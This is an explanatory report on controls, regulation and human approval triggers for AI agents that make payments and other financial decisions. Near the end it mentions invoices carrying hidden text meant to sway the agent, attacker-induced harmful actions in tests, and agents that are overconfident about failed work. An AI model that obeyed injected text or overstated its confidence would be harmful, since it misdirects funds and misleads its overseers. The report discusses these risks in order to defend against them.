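METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes perhaps the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The measure is useful for tracking progress, but a bank cannot use an agent that gets half its payments wrong, and it is hard to tell from a 50% horizon how long a task the agent can complete 99% of the time.

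Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 24 hours. If its chance of failing were the same in every minute, its 99% horizon would be about 21 minutes. But Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts Gus Hamilton's finding that agents are more likely to fail early in a task than later, which makes short tasks riskier than a constant rate implies. With Hamilton's fitted curve, the 99% horizon in this example is little more than a minute. Another curve fits the data about equally well and gives around 25 minutes. Ord slightly prefers the first curve but thinks the data cannot settle which is right.

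METR does not publish a 99% horizon. One of the measure's main developers estimated in a January note for METR (2026) that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. The whole set had only about 230 tasks in March, when METR (2026) calculated that using other reasonable curves could double its estimates of recent models' 80% horizons. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow in a similar way to those at 50% and 80%. If so, a bank could use the published horizons to judge how fast agents are improving, but not whether an agent is reliable enough to make payments.

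An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. METR reports that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had varying results on the rest. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) similarly criticizes the 50% horizon for not distinguishing a consistent agent from one that works perfectly on some runs and fails badly on others.

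This difference matters a great deal to a bank, because it can keep an agent away from a type of task the agent always fails, but unpredictable failures can affect any payment. Li and colleagues ran each of their business tasks 20 times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks correctly every time. If its failures had been spread evenly and independently over the tasks, it would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so a short trial could easily have made it look dependable.

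Results on software tasks may not carry over to other work either. In the METR note from January, horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizon estimates based on benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

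### One error, many payments

Much of a bank's work consists of short tasks repeated many times. METR treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so we can learn little about such work from even a very long time horizon. Whether the errors are separate or have a common cause matters more.

Suppose an insurer makes 40 payments an hour, averaging £1,400 each, into the bank account of a national chain of repair garages. An agent updating the chain's record enters a wrong account number. Every later payment goes to the wrong account, even if the agent that prepares the payments never makes a mistake. The loss is the number of payments per hour, times the average payment, times the hours until somebody notices. After six hours it is 40 × £1,400 × 6, or £336,000.

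If each of those 240 payments instead had its own 1% chance of going to the wrong account, the insurer would expect to misdirect two or three of them, worth about £3,360. If all the payments depend on one record with a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer would usually lose nothing and occasionally lose £336,000. A low average error rate therefore does not rule out a large loss when many actions depend on one record.

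The usual check, which compares each payment with the account on file, will pass all 240 payments because the file itself is wrong. The insurer needs to check the change to the record, for example by calling the garage chain on a number it already had. Since this is one check instead of 240, the insurer can do it thoroughly.

If the wrong number gets through, the loss depends mainly on how long the payments continue. The error triggers no alert, so the first warning may be a complaint from a garage. If that takes a working week of 40 hours to arrive, the loss by then is £2.24 million. The hours in the formula should run until the payments stop, because stopping them can take longer than noticing the error, as Knight's staff found. The insurer may recover some of the money afterwards, so the result is an upper estimate of the final loss.

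The faster an agent works, the sooner its errors need to be caught. At 400 payments an hour, the insurer would lose the same £336,000 in 36 minutes. A limit on the total paid can help when nobody is watching. If the checkpoint held all payments to a newly changed account after the first £50,000, it would stop this error after 35 average payments, in less than an hour. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that problems caused by a bank's agents can be hard to spot in real time and can compound while the agents keep working.

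### Correct actions that do harm together

Sometimes an incident happens even though no agent makes a mistake. Suppose a company's account holds £100,000. One agent reads the balance and releases £80,000 to suppliers. At the same moment, a second agent, whose job is to earn interest on spare cash, reads the same balance and moves £70,000 into a savings account that the company can't withdraw from for a month. Each action is sensible given the balance the agent read, but together they leave the account £50,000 overdrawn.

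Testing either agent alone would not reveal this problem. The checkpoint has to look up the balance again just before each action runs, instead of relying on the figure the agent read earlier. It also has to set the money aside before checking the next action.

Joe Vaccaro, a Cisco executive, gives an invented example in SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026). One agent doubles a database's capacity because it is slow, another cuts capacity to save money, and a third sends more traffic to it. The database goes down within two minutes, and no agent's log shows an error.

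Vaccaro also cites three cloud outages from 2025, none of which required AI agents. At Amazon Web Services, a delayed system replaced a newer configuration with an older one just as another system was deleting the older one. Cisco sells monitoring products, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the outages show that ordinary automated systems can already fail this way.

Agents can also keep undoing each other's work. A fraud agent might block a customer's card, and a service agent might unblock it because the customer has passed an identity check. The fraud agent then detects the same suspicious pattern and blocks the card again. A rule that only a person may reverse a fraud block would end the loop.

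When agents affect each other like this, it can be hard to work out afterwards where a problem began. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, warns in *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) that a flaw in one agent can spread through others, making it unclear where the flaw started and who is responsible. To explain the overdrawn account, an investigator would need to know what balance each agent had read and when, which a log of the two transfers alone would not include.

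## Finding out which checks the rules require

A regulator can fine a firm for breaking a binding rule. Guidance isn't binding, but supervisors use it to decide what to ask, so a firm that departs from it should be ready to explain why. Most of what regulators have written about AI agents is guidance. The binding rules that specify checks most precisely are older and seldom mention AI. They cover a type of action, such as sending an order to an exchange, and apply whether a clerk, an ordinary program or an AI agent proposes it.

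A firm can therefore start by listing the actions its agent can take. For each action, it needs to know what must happen first, who must be able to stop it and what the firm must record. The answers differ between countries, and for some common actions, including most edits to a firm's own records, no law requires a particular check.

### Orders to buy or sell shares

Stock trading has the most detailed rules. In the United States, brokers must follow SEC Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, under which the SEC penalised Knight Capital. The EU equivalent, a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6, applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm. EU law's definition of algorithmic trading covers an AI agent that chooses the timing, price or quantity of an order with little human involvement. The UK kept RTS 6 in its own law when it left the EU.

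Both rules require checks before an order reaches the market.

| What the check looks at | US: Rule 15c3-5 | EU: RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Price** | Reject orders outside appropriate price limits | Block or cancel orders outside set price limits, both singly and over a period |
| **Value** | Reject orders that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit | Block orders of unusually large value, and limit market and credit risk |
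| **Volume** | Reject orders above an appropriate size, singly or over a short period | Block orders for an unusually large number of shares |
| **Repeated execution** | Reject orders that look like duplicates | Switch off a strategy after a set number of repeats until a designated person turns it back on, and cap the number of messages sent |
| **Permission** | Reject orders in securities that the customer or trader may not trade | Block orders from a trader who lacks permission for that security |

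The check on repeated execution applies directly to the Knight case. Knight's router made roughly 1,500 trades a second. A limit of 10,000 repeats would have shut it down in about seven seconds, without anyone needing to understand the fault first.

Neither rule sets numerical limits. A firm chooses its own and has to defend them afterwards, so it can have every control on the list and still be badly exposed. Citigroup's London desk had a hard limit on the value of each stock order, but that limit was thousands of times the size of the orders the trader intended. RTS 6 also requires firms to apply limits, where appropriate, to a whole trading desk or client as well as to single orders, which helps guard against an agent that splits a large order.

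Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of the checks, with a narrow exception for some that another broker can perform. The broker may buy the software from a vendor, but it can't let the vendor or the customer set the limits. A broker whose client trades through an AI agent therefore has to run its own checks, however good the client's are.

RTS 6 is more specific about stopping. A firm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, on every trading venue. The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent function, such as risk management, must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. The firm may send an order that its controls have blocked only as a temporary exception. The risk function must first verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, whereas the trader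 at Citigroup could override most of the warnings alone.

The American rule relies more on automatic rejection. It does not mention a kill switch, though surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately.

A US broker must keep a written description of its controls, review them at least once a year and have its chief executive certify each year that they comply. An EU firm must be able to trace every order to an algorithm and to a trader, desk or client. It must also record each material change to its trading software, including who made the change and who approved it. Replacing an AI agent's model or rewriting its instructions would probably count as a material change, since either can alter how the agent trades. A firm would struggle to keep that record if its vendor updated the model without notice.

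### Payments

The trading rules do not apply to the invoice agent, but two checks in EU payment law do. When a customer pays online, the bank must normally verify their identity with two independent factors, such as a password and a phone. It must also show the customer the amount and the payee, and tie the authorisation to both. If software changes either one afterwards, the authorisation is no longer valid.

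This gives the customer a chance to notice that the agent has prepared a payment of €4.82 instead of €4,820, but it will not help if the customer approves without reading. There are also several exemptions, including one for secure payment systems that only businesses use, and many invoice agents would probably run in such a system.

Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer in euros. If they do not match, the bank warns the customer, who may pay anyway. This is in effect a soft block. It works as intended when a person reads the warning, but an agent acting for the customer might ignore it and continue. A firm that lets an agent prepare payments can turn the warning into a hard stop at its own checkpoint, so that a mismatch always goes to a person.

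Businesses that send many payments as one batch may opt out of the comparison. Firms usually pay large numbers of suppliers in batches, so a firm that automates its invoices could lose this check just as more of its payments go out without anyone looking at them.

### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A bank may automate such a refusal only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can explain their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

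The bank must therefore check the law first, when it designs the process. Article 22 does not require a person to approve each refusal in advance. A bank can have a loan officer review every refusal before it takes effect, which means the decision is no longer fully automated, or it can automate refusals on one of the permitted grounds and have staff review them on request. If an agent refuses 300 applications a week and one applicant in 20 objects, the officers would read 300 files under the first arrangement and 15 under the second. The second takes much less staff time, but it leaves errors uncorrected for applicants who do not object.

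The first arrangement works only if the officer actually makes the decision. European data protection authorities do not count a routine click as human involvement. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A bank may therefore still fall under Article 22 even if it calls its agent's output a "recommendation".

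The bank also needs to be able to explain a decision later. In 2025, the court held in another case that a person is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A general description of the model would not be enough, so the bank should store the data the agent used and the steps that led to the refusal.

The UK has loosened its version of these rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, firms may automate most significant decisions as long as they tell people and let them contest the result with a human reviewer. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

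The EU's AI Act adds requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category, and an agent that pays a company's invoices is not on the high-risk list.

Article 14 of the Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be aware of automation bias. The article does not require a person to approve each decision, except that two people must verify certain identifications made from faces or other biometric data. A lender could therefore comply with Article 14 while its system scores thousands of applicants a day without a person approving each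 score, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the refusals.

The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Older guides still give the 2026 date, and a firm should confirm the new one in the current legal text before relying on the extra time.

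### Denials of care

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has one of the clearest requirements that a person make the decision. It applies to health plans and insurers that use AI or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not the software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. That person must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances.

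SB 1120 restricts only an agent's refusals, not its approvals. Wrongly refusing a scan may leave a patient without treatment, while wrongly approving one means the insurer pays for a scan it didn't have to cover. An insurer can therefore let its agent approve straightforward requests and send everything else to a clinician.

A checkpoint can enforce this with a fixed rule that any proposed action to deny, shorten or replace a treatment for medical reasons needs the login of a clinician with the right licence. The rule has to cover partial refusals too, because an agent that approves six sessions of physiotherapy when the doctor asked for 12 has modified the care.

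Failing closed is less safe here than it is for a payment. If no clinician is available and the checkpoint holds the request, the patient waits, and delay is one of the outcomes the law is meant to control. State deadlines for answering requests also keep running. The insurer needs a second clinician on call or a rule that sends waiting requests to another team well before the deadline.

When an insurer refuses or changes a treatment, it must give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. Regulators may also inspect the software. Neither rule shows that the clinician examined the case properly, but having a name at least makes the clinician easier to question.

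### The FSB's sound practices

The most widely shared guidance on agents in finance comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which published a draft on 10 June 2026 and took comments until 22 July. The draft offers a "menu" of 12 practices, which firms should apply in proportion to their size and the risk of each use. The FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard, and firms that follow them must still comply with local law.

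The tenth practice, on human oversight, matters most for pre-execution checks. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft described six models of oversight, and the strictest requires a person to approve every decision. For agents, the FSB favoured "human-in-command", in which people set and oversee the limits on what an agent may do, because approving each decision does not scale. It also expected firms with many agents to need "AI-in-the-loop" monitoring, in which an AI system alerts people when an agent's performance or behaviour changes.

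On its own, human-in-command could leave a large payment with no approver. The final report, published in October, addresses this more directly by saying that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). A trigger is a condition that the checkpoint can test. For the invoice agent, it might be a payment above €10,000, a supplier the bank has never paid or an account number that changed in the past month. People decide in advance which kinds of payment need approval, and an approver sees only those.

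A good trigger uses facts that the agent cannot alter. If the condition is "the agent is unsure", an agent that confidently misreads an invoice will never ask for help. The amount and the date the account number changed are much safer because they come from the bank's own systems. To catch the misread €4.82, the bank would also need a trigger for payments far below the supplier's usual range.

The final text also expands the guidance on governance, documentation, human oversight and outside suppliers, according to an analysis by the law firm Skadden reported in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險* (葉, 2026). The text introduces "least agency", the principle that a firm should give an agent only the permissions and access it needs for its task. The invoice agent needs to read supplier records and create payments, but it does not need to edit the records. Without permission to edit them,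 it could not cause the kind of error that sent 240 payments to one wrong account in the previous section's example.

The FSB also wants each agent to have a unique identifier, so that a firm's systems can tell agents from human users and trace what each one did. 葉 lists this among the main additions on agents. If an agent uses a clerk's login, the log misleadingly shows the clerk preparing a payment she never saw, and dual approval becomes harder to enforce. An agent resembles a new employee in this respect, who gets a personal account and limited permissions on the first day. But while a bank can discipline an employee who misuses an account, it has to name a person who is responsible for an agent.

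### What US examiners look at

This year, American bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their main guidance on managing the risks of models, such as those that banks use to estimate credit losses. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance in April to replace a long-standing version. They considered these kinds of AI too new and fast-changing to include, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were relying on their existing frameworks for AI and that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future", according to Quartz (2026).

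On 4 November, the OCC (2026) issued a guide for its examiners that does cover agents. Following a White House executive order, the guide uses the term "super intelligence" for ordinary AI systems, including those banks already have. Its 16 components range from permitted uses to internal audit.

Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure grow, with less weight given to how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This is sensible, and it counts against the common habit of saving the strictest review for the newest model, since unsophisticated software like Knight's router can also cause serious losses.

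The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank may document before deploying an agent: what the agent is for, who or what can start it, which systems it can reach, what actions it could take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. For the invoice agent, that document could also serve as the checkpoint's specification. The checkpoint should refuse any action the document doesn't list as permitted.

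The guide distinguishes two kinds of human control. "Human-in-the-loop" means that a person reviews and approves an action before it runs, while "human-on-the-loop" means that a person monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The need for practical ability is easy to overlook. Staff at Knight arguably had the authority to intervene but not the ability. Someone monitoring instant payments can stop the next one but hardly ever the current one. The choice depends on the potential consequences, how much the agent does by itself, whether staff can reverse the action and how many actions there are.

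For more consequential agents, a bank may also test how it would detect a failure, suspend the agent and continue the work without it. Morrison Foerster adds that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm.

None of this is binding. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the guide, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and it has told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. But a bank that cannot answer the guide's questions is likely to have a difficult examination, particularly if its existing risk controls do not cover its AI agents.

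### British examples and the industry's response

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) publishes examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), which appeared in October and was last updated on 1 December. The examples come from the FCA's supervision of firms, its contacts with industry, and the schemes in which it helps firms test AI. They are not rules, so to fine a firm, the FCA would still have to show that the firm broke a binding rule, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

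Examples help someone design a check because they show what a regulator has seen and disliked. But supervisors may come to treat an example as a requirement, even for firms it does not suit. In the FSB's case study, a large bank has analysts approve each fraud rule that an agent proposes. If supervisors expected every bank to do this, a small bank with a few simple rules might have to hire analysts for little benefit.

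The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large banks and brokers, welcomed the FSB's leadership in its reply of 21 July. UK Finance has complained that regulators' expectations of AI agents are unclear. A firm that does not know what its supervisor will accept may approve far too much by hand or not use agents at all.

The final texts do not fully settle what supervisors will expect. The FSB's practices remain voluntary, and the OCC's guide often uses "may" and "could". But a voluntary practice can become an expectation without a new rule. Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the June draft as likely to influence supervisory practice, and the FSB's members include the authorities that examine the world's largest banks.

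Firms now know from the more detailed final FSB report that they should have approval triggers, but they still have to choose them. No regulator has said whether €10,000 is a reasonable limit for an invoice agent, and a single figure would suit few firms anyway.

A bank can protect itself by writing down why it chose each trigger. Suppose it finds that invoices above €10,000 make up 4% of its invoices but 70% of the money it pays out. That is a good reason to set the limit there, and an examiner can check it. The fact that other banks use the same figure is a much weaker reason.

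### Required checks by type of action

The table brings the requirements together. Where an action falls under more than one row, the firm has to meet all of them.

| Action | Check before it takes effect | Who must be able to stop or change it | What to record | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share order through a US broker** | Price, size, credit limit, duplicates, permission | The broker, through controls that it alone directs | Description of the controls, annual review, chief executive's certificate | Binding |
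| **Share order by algorithm in the EU** | Price, value, volume, repeated execution, permission | Staff who can cancel all open orders at once | The algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order; software changes | Binding |
| **Online payment in euros** | The customer confirms the amount and payee; the bank compares name and account number | The customer | Proof that the customer authorised the payment | Binding, with exemptions |
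| **Refusing credit to a person in the EU** | A legal ground for automating the decision, or a real decision by a person | A reviewer, at the applicant's request | Enough to explain the individual decision | Binding |
| **Credit scoring, or pricing life and health insurance, with AI in the EU** | Trained overseers in place; no approval of each decision | Overseers who can reverse the output or halt the system | Automatic logs for at least six months | Binding from 2 December 2027 under the Digital Omnibus |
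| **Denying, delaying or changing care in California** | A licensed clinician decides on medical necessity | The clinician | The name of the professional responsible | Binding |
| **Other actions by a financial firm's agent** | Human approval when a risk-based trigger applies | Staff with the authority and practical ability to intervene | The agent's own identifier and what it did | Guidance (FSB, OCC) |
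| **Internal draft at a US bank** | Lighter checks, in line with the consequences of an error | The member of staff who uses the draft | The permitted use of the system | Guidance (OCC) |

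## Deciding which actions run freely, need approval or are forbidden

The FSB tells firms to set triggers for human approval but lets them choose the triggers. A firm can choose them by listing every action its agent can take and sorting the actions into four groups: those that run freely, those that run within limits, those that need a person's approval, and those that are forbidden.

### Listing the actions

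The list should include every action the agent's permissions allow, not only those its job requires. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, notes that an agent's range of actions depends on which tools it has and what it is permitted to do with them. If an invoice agent's login also allows it to delete suppliers, the list should include that action, even if nobody expects the agent to take it.

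*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), sorts agents' actions into twelve classes, which range from reading data through drafting text and moving funds to creating further agents. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC. Under the draft, a firm would list which classes each agent may and may not use, then compare both lists with the agent's actual credentials, because an agent described as read-only may have a login that can write. Teams of agents also need a joint list. For example, if one agent looks up a supplier, another builds the payment and a third submits it, the team can pay suppliers even though no single agent can.

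One tool may need several entries, since "update supplier" can change a phone number or a bank account. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classified 536 tools that agents use and let the class depend on the values in each request. They advise specifying exactly what a safe request looks like, as well as looking for dangerous words. For example, a database command that starts with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something.

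Sources differ on how to handle an action that is not on the list. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies the prohibitions first, then the permissions, and sends everything else to a person. IMDA suggests refusing new actions that have no policy. Refusal is probably better for payments, because an approver has no guidance on what to check in an unfamiliar request.

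### Measuring what an action could do

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Waghmare and Sufi divide reversibility into five classes. The table applies these classes to supplier payments.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No effect** | Nothing has changed | Run | Reading an invoice |
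| **Restorable** | The agent can put back the earlier state itself, and no outsider has seen the change | Run, then notify | Editing an internal note |
| **Compensable** | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Scheduling a payment that staff can still cancel |
| **Hard to recover** | A person or an outside process has to put it right | Ask each time | Changing who can log in |
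| **Irreversible** | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Never without a person | Emailing one supplier's prices to another |

People can easily overestimate what a firm can undo. Waghmare and Sufi gave each tool a draft class and Sufi then reviewed a sample, using AI help at both stages. They had classed 31 of the sampled tools as restorable, but Sufi put only two in that class. Of the 148 ratings in the review, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. This suggests that two people at a bank should sort the actions separately and discuss the differences, although the review was not an independent test.

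Firms should also test each method of undoing an action. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file removed the agent's error but also erased any edits a colleague had made since. Similarly, restoring last night's copy of a supplier record could bring back the right bank account but lose a phone number correction someone made this morning.

A firm can also compare how many hours it has to undo an action with how long an error usually takes to surface. Staff can easily cancel a payment due tomorrow, but if the firm would first learn of an error from a supplier's complaint next week, it should treat the payment as irreversible.

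Reversibility alone can't sort payments, however. Hsu and colleagues class all movements of funds as irreversible, and under the suggested policy a person would then have to approve a £12 stationery invoice. Five other measures help:

- **Size.** For a payment, this is the amount compared with the supplier's usual range. Unusually small amounts count as well, as the invoice misread as €4.82 showed.
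- **People affected.** The firm counts everyone the action touches and the later actions that depend on it. A bank account number belongs to one supplier, but hundreds of payments may use it.
- **Legal effect.** A lawyer can answer this once for each type of action: does it bind the firm, or change what a client is owed or entitled to?
- **Novelty.** The firm counts earlier payments to the same supplier and the days since its details changed. It can also flag any invoice more than twice the supplier's median.
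- **Repetition.** The firm estimates how often the same action will recur. If it recurs often, a person can approve the pattern once.

A standing approval of this kind needs narrow terms. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends tying it to a specific command, set of values or resource, and making it revocable. For example, the approval should cover "£850 a month to this landlord's account" rather than "all rent payments".

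An action's highest risk score should decide whether it runs freely, needs approval or is forbidden. If a firm averaged the scores instead, a change of bank details could look harmless because it moves no money and concerns one familiar supplier.

IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review them. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30% and is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%. The first group includes requests for system access, which Dayos considers fully reversible. That seems too generous, because an engineer can withdraw access but the person may already have read confidential files, such as payroll records.

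### When a review pays for itself

Reviewing an action is worth the money when

p × c × L > r

where p is the probability that the action is wrong, c is the chance that the approver catches the error, L is the loss if it goes through, and r is the cost of the review. Suppose 0.5% of payments are wrong, approvers catch 80% of the errors, and a review costs £6, which is nine minutes of a clerk's time at £40 an hour. Review then pays when the loss is above £6 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8), or £1,500.

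The loss can differ from the amount of the payment. If the firm usually recovers 60% of misdirected money, a £1,500 loss corresponds to a £3,750 payment. But the loss should also include harm to suppliers and customers, which a firm may be tempted to leave out. The cost of review should include the delay and the trouble caused by false blocks.

The threshold also changes with the type of payment. If the 0.5% error rate applies to established suppliers and 3% of first payments to new suppliers are wrong, the threshold for first payments is £250. The threshold depends just as much on the catch rate. If tired approvers catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, the threshold for established suppliers doubles from £1,500 to £3,000. If they approve everything, they catch no errors, and review is never worth its cost.

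### Where the rule misleads

The rule depends on accurate probabilities, but firms often guess them. Even careful measurement leaves a wide range. If a firm checks 1,000 payments and finds five errors, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 0.16% and 1.16%, so the threshold could be between £650 and £4,600. It makes sense to start near the lower figure and raise the limit as evidence accumulates.

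Rare, very large losses are a more serious problem. Suppose each payment has a one in 20 million chance of triggering a fault that empties an account holding £50 million. The expected loss is £2.50 per payment, so a £6 review costs more than it could save on average. But a firm that could not survive losing £50 million should not accept that risk to save a few pounds, and nobody can measure such a small probability. A better response is to limit the possible loss, for example by keeping only two days' worth of payments in the account the agent uses.

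The rule also assumes that errors are separate. In the earlier garage chain example, the average payment was just below the £1,500 threshold, yet one wrong account number cost the insurer £336,000. If the insurer instead applies the rule to the account number change, with a 1% chance of error and an 80% chance of catching it, reviewing that change is worth £2,688, far more than a phone call costs.

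### Limits on running totals

A firm won't think of every shared cause in advance, so it also needs limits on running totals. Hsu and colleagues list caps on transactions and on their speed among the controls a firm should record for each agent. The case for such limits rests mostly on arithmetic and on incidents such as Knight Capital's, as there seem to be no published trials with payment agents.

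A daily limit for each supplier would not have helped the insurer much. The garage chain normally receives 320 payments worth £448,000 in an eight-hour day, so its limit would have to be higher than that, and a whole day of payments could go to the wrong account without reaching it. A daily limit catches a sudden surge, but the insurer would still need the £50,000 limit for newly changed accounts, with the running total reset to zero after each change.

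The total for each receiving account should include payments from all of the firm's agents. Otherwise, two agents with limits of £20,000 each could send £40,000 to the same account. The total should also cover the past 24 hours rather than the calendar day, because a £100,000 limit that resets at midnight allows £200,000 to leave between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Limits should apply to the number of actions as well as the amounts involved. An email that is harmless when sent to a supplier once is harmful when sent 5,000 times. Reaching a limit should pause further actions of that kind until a person has reviewed the pattern. That person needs to see the earlier actions too, because the latest payment may look ordinary on its own.

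### Sorting by type, amount or stated confidence

Sorting actions by type covers everything on the list, but it is coarse. Waghmare and Sufi used recorded test runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to calculate when different rules would have required approval. Of 770 harmless runs that had succeeded, only 118 would have finished without interruption if a person had to approve every action that changed something. Requiring approval only for the most serious types raised this to 312, but covered just nine of 29 harmful actions that attackers had induced, compared with 18 under the stricter rule.

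A rule that also considered the agent's earlier actions covered all 29 cases. Once the agent had read data, it needed approval to contact any outside address not on an approved list. The rule added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. The 29 cases are a small, selected group, but they suggest that the order of actions can matter as much as their type.

A firm needs to sort actions by type first, because some have no amount, including changes to bank details, which can do the most damage. It then needs to sort each type of payment by amount, to separate a £40 invoice from a £40,000 one.

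The evidence so far is discouraging for sorting actions by the model's stated confidence, a convenient method because the agent would ask for help only when it was unsure. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Another run of the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct. The last column shows how often a correct solution would get a higher estimate than an incorrect one, where 50% is no better than chance.

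| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Correct ranked above incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Across all the methods tested, 62% of the success estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%. A firm that skipped review when the estimate was that high would have missed most of the failures.

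Statistical correction can make the estimates accurate on average, and it removed nearly all the overconfidence for GPT-5.2-Codex. But it can't make a model better at telling good work from bad. A model that gave every task a 35% chance of success would be right on average but useless for deciding which tasks to review.

Other results are mixed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence was useful for ranking tasks but needed correction before it could be used as a probability. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search made agents more overconfident, which is a concern for an agent that looks up suppliers. Training may help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for estimates that matched their results, and they learned to identify early the tasks they would fail,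 though the tests used text-based simulations. Newer models may also do better than the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested. Neither possibility gives a bank a reason to rely on an agent's confidence for payments today.

A fraudulent invoice could also contain hidden text meant to convince the model that the payment is routine. AWS therefore advises against letting a model that reads untrusted material decide how risky a request is, and recommends fixed logic instead. Low stated confidence can still be a reason to send a payment to a person, but high confidence should never remove a review that another rule requires.

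### Degrees of autonomy in the Mills Review

The FCA's board commissioned a review of AI in retail finance from Sheldon Mills, a senior official at the regulator. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, describes degrees of autonomy by the role that remains for the person:

1. **Operator.** The person uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise the terms of a product.
2. **Collaborator.** The person and the AI system plan and act together, as when they compare savings products.
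3. **Consultant.** The AI system leads and the person gives guidance. It might build a plan for switching accounts and ask for the customer's preferences.
4. **Approver.** The AI system prepares a transfer or an application, and the person authorises the key steps.
5. **Observer.** The AI system acts within limits that people set in advance, and the person monitors the results.

Mills does not predict that every use will reach the last stage. He expects firms to automate routine tasks that are easy to reverse and to apply stronger controls to actions that are high in value or materially affect a customer's outcome. He leaves firms to decide where in the process to involve a person.

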